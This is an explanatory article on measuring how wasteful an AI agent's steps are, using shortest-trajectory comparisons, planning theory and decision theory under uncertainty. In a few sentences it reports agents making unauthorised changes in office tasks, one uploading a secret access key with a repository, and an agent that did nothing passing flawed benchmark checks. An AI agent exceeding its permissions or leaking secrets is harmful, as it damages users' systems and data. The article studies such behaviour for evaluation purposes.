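# Judging Whether an AI Agent's Steps Were Necessary by Comparison with the Shortest Adequate Trajectory

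## What an unnecessary step is, and three questions that define it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as clicking, typing, running commands or calling other software. It observes the result of each action before choosing the next. Each action on the agent's environment is a *step*, and the full sequence of steps, together with the observations they returned, is a *trajectory*. Evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Every task has a *success condition*, such as a database in the right state or a correct final answer. A trajectory that meets the condition, including any limits on side effects, is *adequate*.

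Agents often take a roundabout route to success. To measure how roundabout it was, evaluators compare the agent's trajectory with a counterfactual, the *shortest adequate trajectory*. This is the adequate trajectory with the fewest steps or, when steps use different amounts of resources, the one that uses the least in total. "Necessary" has several meanings, so the same run can look wasteful under one and sensible under another.

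A small bookkeeping task shows the difficulty. An agent must enter the amount of an invoice in a ledger. The invoice is in one of four folders, A to D. The agent cannot search them, only open them, and their names give no hint. The task succeeds if the ledger shows the right amount, the agent took that amount from the invoice itself, nothing else has changed, and the agent has submitted the entry. Here is a run that succeeds:

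1. Open folder A.
2. Open folder B.
3. Open folder A again.
4. Open folder C, which holds the invoice.
5. Read the invoice.
6. Open the ledger.
7. Write the amount.
8. Reopen the ledger to check the entry.
9. Submit.

### What a pass mark hides

This run passes, and so would a run that went straight to folder C. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which proposes a way to audit the procedures that agents follow, criticizes the usual metrics for giving a 20-turn success the same score as a 3-turn success. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both reach the correct answer, one in 3 steps and the other in 15. Averages over many tasks can also differ in this way. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 harder tasks in that paper's benchmark, but Astra averaged 26.2 tool calls per task and Kimi averaged 62.4.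 These averages include failed runs, and the two models may not have solved the same 28 tasks.

This problem extends beyond a few bad models. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people do the work of a ride-booking agent and used their median effort on each task as the standard. Of 496 successful agent trajectories, about one in ten stayed within that standard on both tool calls and messages to the user.

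Unnecessary steps most obviously waste time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, and estimates that a person with basic computer skills could do it in under 30 seconds. It also reports that steps late in a run could take three times as long as steps at the start, because the model rereads a record of all the earlier steps before each new one.

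That rereading costs money too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that the text going into the model accounts for most of the bill. Extra steps cost more than they seem to because the model rereads the whole record at each step. Suppose each step adds one page to the record. The model then rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 pages over five steps and 36 pages over nine, so a run 1.8 times as long involves 3.6 times as much rereading.

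Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while in the more expensive runs the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This is a correlation, and a model may repeat steps because the run has already gone wrong. Still, it seems unlikely that the repetition helped.

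Each extra step also gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *N* steps right with probability *p*^*N*. At *p* = 0.98, that is 90% for five steps and 83% for nine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, since agents can recover from a mistake and one mistake can make the next more likely. So far, agents have recovered poorly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, though the later parts of a task may also be harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) adds that on a live screen, the interface can change during each additional turn.

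The argument from exposure also has an exception, since some extra steps lower the risk of failure. Step 8 of the invoice run is an extra step, but it would reveal a mistyped amount.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

*Does any shorter adequate trajectory exist?* Someone who had been told the folder would need five steps: open C, read the invoice, open the ledger, write the amount, submit. The agent took nine, so four of the nine are excess. This is the *hindsight standard*, which judges steps against the best course for someone who already knew the facts that the agent had to discover. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, gives the standard way to turn the comparison into a score:

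η = L\* / L_agent

Here L\* is the length of the shortest successful trajectory and L_agent is the number of actions the agent took; a failed run scores zero. The invoice run scores 5/9, or about 0.56. Roitman pairs this with a redundancy rate, the share of the agent's actions that appear in no optimal trajectory, which is 4/9 here. The two numbers add up to one only because this run contains the whole five-step route. An agent that did the job by a quite different nine-step route would also score 5/9 but have a much higher redundancy rate. An evaluator who compares lengths therefore learns how many steps were excess, but not always which ones.

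*Would this trajectory still succeed without the step?* The evaluator answers this with a *deletion test*, removing the step and checking whether the rest of the run still succeeds, without considering other routes. Suppose an agent opens a ledger by clicking through three nested menus when a keyboard shortcut would have worked. The run fails if any one click is removed, so every click counts as necessary by this test, even though the shortcut would have made the trajectory shorter. Planning theorists call such plans *irreducible* and have studied them extensively. If a run still succeeds without some step, the remaining steps form a shorter adequate trajectory, which proves that the run was longer than it had to be. But a run may still be far too long even if none of its steps can be removed this way.

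Researchers who study written reasoning make a similar distinction. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. The paper separates whether the model produced a passage in vain from whether the model still needs it, and notes that these questions can have different answers. It applies its measure only to correct runs. The same restriction makes sense for actions, because no step can have been necessary for success in a run that failed.

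*Would a sensible agent have taken the step with what it knew then?* This is the *foresight standard*, which judges a step only by what the agent knew or could have inferred when it took it. Steps 1 and 3 of the invoice run are the same action, and by hindsight each is one excess step. By foresight only step 3 is excess, because the agent had already seen what was in A by then, whereas at step 1 it had to start somewhere and A was as good a guess as any. The hindsight standard also rewards luck, since an agent that happened to open C first would get a perfect score without having chosen any better.

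Hindsight and foresight judgments differ mostly on *information-gathering steps*, which reveal something without changing the state that the evaluator grades. Liu and colleagues point out that extra calls can be justified when a receipt is hard to read or looks like a duplicate. Han and colleagues make the same point about an agent that checks travel times to several pickup points before it books. In 22 comparisons they report, two successful bookings of the same ride differed only in the number of tool calls. Human judges rated the run with fewer calls more efficient 11 times and the run with more calls more efficient 11 times. The sample is small, but the even split suggests that counting calls does not distinguish useful checks from unnecessary ones.

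### Choices that come before any count

So far, we have assumed that the run has nine steps, that each step counts equally, and that the success condition is correct.

An agent's efficiency can look very different depending on the unit counted. *OSWorld 2.0* ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 108 desktop tasks in two ways. With one action per step, the model averaged 190.5 steps. When it could send several actions at once, it averaged 103 steps and 481.8 actions, so batching cut the steps by nearly half but multiplied the actions by two and a half. The choice of unit can also reverse the ranking of two models. In an audit of 32 receipts that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-6.1 Sol made 14 calls in 12 rounds and GPT-6.1 Terra made 50 calls in 9 rounds. An invoice agent that could also batch its actions could open all four folders in a single round, and a count of rounds would then barely reflect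 the searching.

Differences in what counts as a step also distort comparisons with people. *ComponentBench* (2026) warns that one step in Browser-Use, a framework for web agents, can include up to four basic actions, which makes the agent look more efficient than it is when its step count is compared with a person's. *OfficePrism* (2026) treats its step counts as only a rough guide when comparing harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), because each harness counts in its own units. In the invoice run, each action counts as one step.

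The next question is how much each kind of unnecessary step should count. Han and colleagues estimated these weights from human preferences and found that an unneeded message to the user counts about twice as much as an unneeded tool call, with an uncertainty interval from 1.4 to almost 3. At that ratio, an invoice agent that asks its user where to look adds the equivalent of two unneeded calls. Asking is better if the agent would otherwise have opened three wrong folders, and worse if its first guess would have been right. The preferences come from Chinese ride-booking, so the ratio may be different for bookkeeping. *CARE-PO* (2026), a method for training agents to make fewer calls, penalizes a repeated call twice. A rule of that kind would correctly add a penalty for opening folder A a second time, but it would also add one for reopening the ledger unless it took into account that the ledger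 had changed in between.

Other evaluators count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, instead of steps. *OS-SPEAR* (2026) weights each output token three times as heavily as an input token, in line with what providers charge. Token counts and dollar costs can also diverge. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) plotted agents' accuracy against each, and the two plots differed. When prices differ, the shortest adequate trajectory may not be the cheapest.

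Does thinking count? A count of steps leaves it out because it does nothing to the environment, but it can take most of an agent's time. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents on 39 desktop tasks. Planning took 53% of the time for one agent and 75% for the other, while actions took less than 2% for both. So an agent that takes fewer steps by thinking longer can finish later than before. For this reason, Han and colleagues left out models with hidden reasoning, which keeps their comparison clean but means it doesn't cover those models. A moment's thought would have kept the invoice agent from taking step 3, but it could not have worked out by thinking that it should begin with C.

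The last choice is what "adequate" includes, which can change the minimum a lot. The five-step figure depends on the rule that the amount must come from the invoice itself. Without that rule, someone who already knew the amount would need only three steps: open the ledger, write, and submit. The same nine-step run would then have six excess steps. If the rule stays and the agent must also check the saved entry, the minimum is six steps and the excess is three. Every trajectory that meets a strict condition also meets a looser one, so loosening the condition can lower the minimum but never raise it.

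In the extreme case, the shortest adequate trajectory has zero steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. It passed 38% of them. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the checker accepted an agent that did nothing. If a careful agent looked up the fare rules before refusing such a task, every lookup would count as unnecessary. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), researchers have since corrected dozens of invalid tasks in a revised version, τ-Bench Verified.

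A success condition may also accept runs it should reject because it ignores side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and checks separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether it changed anything it had no permission to change. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal also made an unauthorised change. The share falls to 4.1% when tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the agent should have asked for clarification, are excluded. A checker that tests only for the goal would accept all the runs with unauthorised changes as candidates for the shortest adequate trajectory. In one *OSWorld 2.0* case, an agent uploaded a code repository as instructed but uploaded a secret access key with it. If the success condition covers only the upload, a more careful agent that first checked the files for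 secrets would be judged to have taken an unnecessary step.

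## Planning theory: shortest plans and plans from which nothing can be removed

Automated planning is the branch of AI that studies how a program can work out a sequence of actions before it acts. Researchers in the field have been looking for useless actions in plans since at least the early 1990s. They use simplified models in which "shortest" and "removable" have exact definitions, so they can prove how hard it is to find each kind of unnecessary step.

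### The planning problem

A *classical planning problem* consists of facts, a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each fact is true or false at any moment. The start state lists the facts that are true at the beginning, and the goal lists those that must be true at the end. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the program can take it, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Nakhost and Müller (2010), in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*, write the result of taking action *a* in state *s* as

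new state = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is the set of facts true now, minus those that *a* makes false, plus those that *a* makes true. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. An *optimal plan* has the lowest total cost, or the fewest actions if they all cost the same. So a plan corresponds to an adequate trajectory, and an optimal plan to a shortest adequate trajectory.

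The invoice task from the previous section fits this form. "Read the invoice" has the precondition that folder C is open, and its effect is that the agent has the amount. "Write the amount" requires the amount and an open ledger. "Submit" requires an open ledger with the amount in it. The start state includes the fact that the invoice is in folder C, because classical planning assumes the planner knows the start state completely. It also assumes an action always has its listed effects.

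### How hard it is to find the shortest plan

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm always solves them in polynomial time. Part of the difficulty is that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. For example, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

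*Time and Space Bounds for Planning* shows that finding a shortest plan and finding a lowest-cost plan are also PSPACE-complete. Asking for the best plan therefore does not move the problem into a harder class in the general case, but it can in simpler cases. *Parameterized Complexity and Kernel Bounds for Hard Planning Problems* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2012) considers whether a plan of at most *k* steps exists when actions have no preconditions and change at most two facts each. This question is still NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Finding *some* plan is easy in this case. A planner can work backwards, choosing as the last action one that contradicts nothing in the goal, crossing off the goal facts it supplies, and repeating until the start state covers the rest. The resulting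 plan may be much longer than necessary, and it can be hard to tell whether a shorter one exists.

These results describe the worst case, and planners do prove many plans optimal in practice. The standard method is A\* search. For each state it has reached, the program adds *g*, the cost of getting there, to *h*, an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true figure. The sum is therefore a lower bound on the cost of any plan that continues from that point. The program always extends the state with the lowest sum. If the next state it picks satisfies the goal at cost 10, every other state still to be extended has a sum of at least 10, which proves that 10 is the minimum. The estimate *h* = 0 is always valid but rules out little, so the search has to work through every state that can be reached at a lower cost than the goal.

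Because such proofs take a lot of computation, many planners return any plan they can find, and the organizers of planning competitions have had to score plans without knowing the minimum. In the 2008 International Planning Competition, a plan's score was the cost of the best known plan divided by its own cost. This is Roitman's efficiency ratio with the best known plan in place of the shortest. Nakhost and Müller used the same formula in their experiments and allowed scores above one for plans that beat the best one from the competition. Such a score shows that the reference plan was not the minimum, but a plan that scores exactly one may not be the minimum either.

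### Grades of justification

One can also look for useless actions in a plan without searching for a different plan. In *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, Fink and Yang (1993) call a plan *justified* if it has no operators (actions) that are unnecessary for the goal. They give several precise definitions of this idea, each stricter than the last.

An action is *backward justified* if it supplies a fact that the goal, or another backward justified action, relies on. It must be the last action to make that fact true before the fact is needed. A program can test this quickly by tracing back from the goal. In the nine-step invoice run, the three visits to folders A and B fail the test because they supply nothing that later steps use. Reopening the ledger passes, even though the ledger was already open, because it is the last action before submission that makes "the ledger is open" true. Fink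 and Yang give the similar example of someone who pours hot water into a cup and then puts the cup in a microwave to make the water hot.

*Well-justified* actions are those whose removal breaks the plan. This is the deletion test applied to one step at a time, and it catches the reopened ledger. It can still miss waste that comes in groups. Fink and Yang's example is a plan for heating a cup of water:

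1. Run water into the cup until it is full.
2. Tip the water out.
3. Refill it.
4. Microwave it.

Step 3 is impossible without step 2, because the cup is already full, and if step 3 is removed, the cup goes into the microwave empty. Every step therefore passes the test, although steps 2 and 3 together are useless.

The test for *greedily justified* actions catches such groups by removing an action, along with any others that this makes impossible, and checking whether the plan still reaches the goal. Here, removing step 2 makes step 3 impossible, so the test removes both, and the plan still works. A plan meets the strictest grade, *perfectly justified*, if no set of actions of any size can be removed without making the plan fail, and this is what "irreducible" means for a trajectory.

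A program can quickly test whether a single action is removable by leaving it out, checking the preconditions of the other actions in order, and checking whether the goal holds at the end. Perfect justification is harder to test because it involves every possible set of actions, and a plan of 30 actions has only 435 pairs but more than a billion sets. Fink and Yang state that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard. *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans* (Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani, 2014) points out that deciding whether a plan contains any removable set is NP-complete. A candidate set can be checked in one pass, but finding one is hard because an action may be removable only together with another far away in the plan, which may in turn depend on a third.

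The quick test relies on a fixed order of actions. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) studies plans that leave the order of some actions open. For such plans, deciding whether even a single action can be removed is NP-complete if the planner may add ordering constraints afterwards to repair the plan.

### Action Elimination

The greedy test leads directly to a method for shortening plans. Nakhost and Müller call it *Action Elimination*, and it works as follows:

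1. Start with the first action and tentatively drop it.
2. Go through the later actions in order. Apply each one whose preconditions hold, and drop each one whose preconditions now fail.
3. Check the goal at the end. If it holds, make all these cuts permanent. If it does not, restore everything.
4. Move to the next remaining action and repeat.

For a plan of *n* actions with at most *p* preconditions each, the running time grows as *n*²*p*.

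*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example in which removing one unnecessary action requires removing another. Four blocks lie on a table, and a robot arm has to put block B on block A. The plan is to pick up C, put C on D, pick up B, and put B on A. Dropping only "pick up C" makes "put C on D" impossible, and dropping only "put C on D" leaves the arm holding C when it should pick up B. Action Elimination drops "pick up C", then drops "put C on D" because it is now impossible, and reaches the goal with the last two actions.

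Action Elimination takes the first cut that works, even if a different cut would leave a shorter plan. Balyo and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller on a ring. Suppose the ring has ten stations, and the traveller has to get from station 1 to station 10, which is adjacent. The plan goes from 1 to 10, back to 1, and then through 2, 3 and so on to 10, for a total of 11 moves. Action Elimination first drops the move from 1 to 10. This makes the move back to 1 impossible, so it drops that too. The remaining nine moves still reach station 10, so the method keeps the cut. No more moves can be removed from this plan, but it is nine times as long as the shortest one, which is just the first move of the original plan.

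Balyo and colleagues proposed a version that calculates the saving from every possible cut before making the largest one. On the ring, dropping the first move saves two moves. Dropping the move back to 1 saves ten, because it leaves the traveller at station 10 and makes the journey round the ring impossible. This version therefore finds the one-move plan. It can still miss the best cut in other cases, so they also built an exact method. Each action gets a yes-or-no variable for whether to keep it, and strict rules require that every kept action has its preconditions and that the goal holds at the end. A weighted MaxSAT solver, which handles this kind of logic problem, then finds the assignment that drops the greatest total cost.

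They tested these methods on plans from three fast planners in nine competition domains. A few of the results:

| Planner and domain | Total cost of plans | Removed by Action Elimination | Removed by patient version | Removed by exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, nomystery | 451 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast Downward, barman | 7,763 | 753 | 780 | 926 |
| Fast Downward, sokoban | 1,239 | 58 | 58 | 102 |
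| Metric FF, transport | 29,674 | 3,013 | 3,035 | 3,035 |
| Madagascar, elevators | 117,641 | 24,096 | 24,728 | 28,933 |

Of the 26 combinations of planner and domain, Action Elimination matched the exact method in 18 and the patient version matched it in 21. Action Elimination is good enough most of the time, but it can miss a lot. In sokoban, it found little more than half of the removable cost.

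Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, present another exact method, which treats the reduction as a planning problem. An optimal planner goes through the original plan in order, keeping each action at its usual cost or skipping it for free, and finds the lowest-cost set of choices that still reaches the goal. Of 700 plans, 283 ended up with a lower cost, by 5.4% on average. In their 2025 article, about 4% of the actions were redundant in plans from LAMA and BFWS, compared with 12% for Madagascar and almost 23% for YAHSP3. In a hiking domain, more than half of YAHSP3's actions were redundant and none of BFWS's were. All these planners were used to find plans quickly. The figures count only actions that can be deleted, so they give a minimum for the waste in these plans and don't measure how far the plans are from optimal.

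### Four moves where two would do

An agent is in room 1 and has to reach room 5. It goes through rooms 2, 3 and 4, which takes four moves. Room 1 also has a door to room 6, and room 6 has a door to room 5, so two moves would have been enough.

The four-move plan is irreducible, meaning that no move or group of moves can be removed from it. Each move must start in the room where the last one ended, so removing earlier moves makes the next one impossible, and removing moves from the end leaves the agent short of room 5. The plan is still twice the minimum length. Its waste is 0% by a deletion test, but its efficiency ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. Roitman's redundancy rate, the share of actions that appear in no optimal trajectory, is 100%, because the two-move route shares no moves with the agent's route.

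An irreducible plan can also be longer than necessary because of the order of its actions. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, describe a lift that starts on floor 3 and has to take one passenger from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from floor 1 to floor 2. Their nine-action plan serves the passengers in that order, and no subset of the actions can be removed, so deletion alone cannot shorten it. If the lift goes to floor 1 first, it can drop that passenger on floor 2, pick up the other one there and finish in eight actions. These are the same actions in a different order, with one trip down left out. Noor and Siddiqui shorten the plan to seven actions by using a second lift, already waiting on floor 1, for the passenger there.

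Searching near the existing plan can find such improvements without solving the whole problem. The second method in Nakhost and Müller's paper explores a limited number of states around each state that the plan passes through. It joins what it finds into one graph and takes the shortest path from start to goal. In the rooms example, even a small search around room 1 would find room 6 and then the door to room 5. The result is the shortest plan in the explored neighbourhood, but a shorter one may lie outside it.

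Another approach is to forbid an action and plan again. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, asked 15 people what they wanted to know about plans they had watched. Of the 168 questions, 75 were about why the plan used some action rather than not using it, the most common type. To answer such questions, they add the user's constraint to the problem and have the planner solve it again, so that the user can compare the two plans. If the user forbids the move from room 1 to room 2, an optimal planner returns the two-move route, which shows that the forbidden move was unnecessary. The deletion test would call the same move necessary, because it keeps the rest of the old plan fixed. Someone who asks whether a step was needed may have either comparison in mind.

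### Landmarks

In the strictest sense, something is necessary if no plan can do without it. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reasoning about plans, defines a *landmark* as a fact that must become true at some point in every plan. Planning researchers also use *action landmark* for an action that occurs in every plan. In the invoice task, the agent cannot succeed without opening folder C, so "folder C is open" is a landmark. In the rooms example, being in room 3 is not a landmark, because the route through room 6 avoids it.

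An action can be necessary within one particular plan without being a landmark of the task. Salerno and colleagues also study actions that every reduction of a given plan must keep, such as the only action in it that supplies a goal fact. A program can identify many of these quickly, and in their 2025 benchmark they made up over 85% of all actions, which helps explain why exact reduction is often fast despite being NP-complete. Every reduction of the four-move plan in the rooms example must keep all four moves, but none of them is a landmark. The two moves of the optimal plan aren't landmarks either, because the longer route doesn't use them. A step that isn't a landmark is therefore not necessarily waste.

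Checking whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, as Kokel and colleagues note, but a simpler test finds some landmarks. It forbids every action that would make the fact true and assumes that no action ever makes any fact false. The set of reachable facts can then only grow, so a program can compute it quickly. This assumption can only make the goal easier to reach, so if the goal is still unreachable, the fact is a landmark. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

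Landmarks give a lower bound on the length of a plan before anyone has found one. The invoice task has five landmarks that are false at the start: folder C is open, the agent has the amount, the ledger is open, the amount is in the ledger, and the entry is submitted. No action makes more than one of them true, so every plan has at least five steps. Sets of alternative actions also give lower bounds. In the rooms example, every route must use one of the two doors out of room 1 and one of the two doors into room 5. No single move does both, so every route takes at least two moves.

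An evaluator who cannot find the shortest plan can combine such a bound with the best plan found so far. If the shortest plan has at least *b* steps, somebody has found a plan of *u* steps, and the agent took *L*, then the agent's efficiency η satisfies

b/L ≤ η ≤ u/L

Suppose an agent took 12 steps, landmarks show that at least 4 are unavoidable, and the best known plan has 6. The agent's efficiency is then between 0.33 and 0.5. An evaluator could report that range without computing the length of the shortest plan.

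### Can language models spot removable actions?

An evaluator might not need a planner if a language model could tell which actions in a plan were removable. One of the seven tasks in *ACPBench* measures this ability. Kokel and colleagues described problems from 13 planning domains in ordinary English and used planning software to work out the correct answers. The questions concern whether a single action or two consecutive actions can be removed. The test set has 130 yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%, and 130 multiple-choice questions, on which it would score 25%.

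With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B scored 90% on the yes-or-no questions and 87% on multiple choice. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 88% and 89%. With 130 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. Many of the smaller models did little better than guessing. The prompt also mattered a great deal. GPT-4o's score on the yes-or-no questions fell from 88% to 59% without examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

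Training helped even more than better prompts. The researchers trained Granite, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions from eight domains and tested it on five others. In those five, its score rose from 42% to 98% on yes-or-no questions and from 16% to 80% on multiple choice. So a small model can learn to recognize removable actions in unfamiliar domains, at least when a planner supplies the training answers.

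All of these models date from 2024, several generations before current ones, so the scores probably understate what models can do now. A more important limitation is that the questions cover at most two actions, always next to each other, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can find a removable group spread across a plan. It also has no questions about cases like the door to room 6, so a model could get every question right and still accept a plan twice as long as necessary.

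### What an agent task would have to supply

Every method in this section requires a complete list of actions, with their preconditions and effects, and an exact statement of the goal. People can write these down for blocks on a table, but usually nobody has done so for an agent that works in a web browser or an office program. The agent often learns what a button does by pressing it.

A necessary step can look useless if the model of the task is incomplete. Suppose the ledger program logs users out after a minute, and reopening the ledger renews the session. If the model leaves out this effect, Action Elimination will remove the reopening step, and the shortened plan will fail at submission in the real program. An incomplete goal can cause the same mistake. If the goal mentions only the ledger entry, Action Elimination can remove a step that notifies the accounts department, even if the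 user asked for it.

Checks are a harder case, because a complete list of actions would not help. In classical planning, "write the amount" always writes the right amount, so looking at the entry afterwards can never change whether the plan succeeds, and every method here will class the check as removable. The search through the folders has the same problem. The start state already contains the location of the invoice, so the optimal plan goes straight to folder C, and the visits to A and B are waste by definition. Classical planning thus always applies the hindsight standard. To judge the search by what the agent knew at the time, the plan would need sensing actions, whose results decide what the agent does next.

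## Theory of acting under uncertainty: steps that were reasonable but turned out useless

*Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) describes a robot that has to make sure a window is locked after 9 pm. The robot knows the window is closed, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. The robot has to check the window first and flip the lock only if the window is unlocked.

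Suppose the window is already locked. The shortest adequate trajectory then has zero steps and the robot took one, so Roitman's efficiency ratio is 0/1. This is the lowest possible score, even though the robot followed the shortest plan that was sure to work. Which trajectory is shortest depends on the state of the world, and the robot did not know that state.

### Belief states and policies

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, replace the fixed sequence with a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet. The agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so its situation is a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, its new belief in state *s′* is

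b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here *T* is the probability that the action moves the world from *s* to *s′*, and the sum runs over every state *s* the agent might have started from. *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to one. If the agent's model of the world is right, the belief state contains everything in its history that would help it predict what comes next. The belief state therefore gives an exact meaning to "what the agent knew when it took the step".

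In the invoice task, the agent starts with a belief of 1/4 for each folder. The best policy is to open folders without repeating any until the invoice turns up. It opens 1, 2, 3 or 4 folders with equal probability, or 2.5 on average, and then needs four more steps to read the invoice, open the ledger, write the amount and submit. The average is 6.5 steps, against a hindsight minimum of 5. For the nine-step run, the beliefs change as follows:

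| Moment in the run | A | B | C | D | Expected steps still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 6.5 |
| After opening A | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 |
| After opening B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| After opening A again | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| After opening C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A searcher who makes no mistakes has an efficiency ratio of 5/5, 5/6, 5/7 or 5/8, depending on where the invoice is. The average is about 0.79, so the searcher appears to waste a fifth of its effort. The average also depends heavily on how much there is to discover. With 100 folders instead of four, the same policy would average about 0.16, so a low score on such a task reflects the filing system more than the agent.

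### The value of information

Ronald Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, asked how much a construction company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid for a contract. The company can calculate its expected profit if it learns that bid before choosing its own, and its expected profit from the best bid it could make without the spy. The difference is the *value of information*, and the company should pay no more than that. Information has no value if the company already has it, or if the company would make the same bid whatever it heard.

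An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to look something up. Suppose the office keeps an index of invoices, and consulting it takes one step. The index replaces an average of 2.5 folder openings with one, which saves 1.5 steps. That is more than the one step needed to consult it, so the best policy is now to consult the index, and the task always takes 6 steps. If there were only two folders, the index would save half a step on average and would not be worth consulting. By the hindsight standard, consulting the index is an excess step in both cases.

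Kaelbling and colleagues treat every action as something that can both change the world and reveal something about it, rather than separating looking from acting. For example, a robot can learn that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall. Opening a folder works the same way, since the agent must open the right one to read the invoice and learns something from each wrong one.

Their *tiger problem* shows how badly the hindsight standard can misjudge an agent's steps. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also listen, for a 1-point penalty, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at once has an expected value of −45. After hearing the tiger once on the left, the agent is 85% sure, but opening the right-hand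 door still has an expected value of −6.5, so it should listen again. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97% sure. If listening were only 65% accurate, it would need to hear the tiger five more times on one side.

The shortest adequate trajectory is a single step, opening the right door. An agent that guesses immediately succeeds half the time, with a ratio of 1. If failed runs score zero, as in Roitman's formula, its average ratio is 0.5. A careful agent listens 2.7 times on average before it opens a door, and its ratio averages about 0.29. Yet the careful agent gains about 4 points per door on average, while the guessing agent loses 45. The efficiency ratio therefore ranks the two agents in the wrong order, mainly because it gives a run that meets the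 tiger a zero, however many points that run loses.

The tiger problem also shows that repeating an action can be useful. Each listen action looks the same in a log, but each gives new evidence because the observations are unreliable, so a rule against duplicate calls would penalize the best policy.

### The invoice run by the foresight standard

We can use the table to score each step of the invoice run. A step's *foresight excess* is the expected length of the remaining task if the agent takes that step and then acts optimally, minus the expected length if it acts optimally at that step too.

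Opening A and then B has an excess of zero. Opening A a second time left the expected number of remaining steps at 5.5, so its excess is one step. This assumes that one look is enough to see what a folder holds. If A had hundreds of files and the agent had only skimmed them, a second look might have been worth the extra step.

An agent that made the same reasonable choices but skipped the second look at A and the final check would have taken seven steps: open A, B and C, read the invoice, open the ledger, write the amount and submit. So by the foresight standard, only two of the nine steps are in question, rather than four. The seven-step reference keeps the agent's own search order because all orders were equally good at the start.

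The run's nine steps now split into three parts. The best policy takes 6.5 steps on average. The invoice was in the third folder the agent tried, which is slightly worse than average luck and adds 0.5. The second look at A and the final check add 2, if the check was not worth making. The hindsight standard combines the extra steps that searching takes on average, the bad luck and the avoidable steps into a single excess of four.

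### When the final check pays

The last doubtful step is reopening the ledger to check the entry. Suppose the check catches every mistake and corrections cost almost nothing. The check is then worthwhile if

probability of a mistake × cost of an unnoticed mistake > cost of checking

Suppose the check counts as a loss of 1 and an unnoticed mistake as a loss of 100. If the agent mistypes the amount 2% of the time, checking avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the agent should check. If it mistypes the amount 0.1% of the time, checking avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the agent should skip the check. Checking and skipping are equally good at a mistake rate of 1%.

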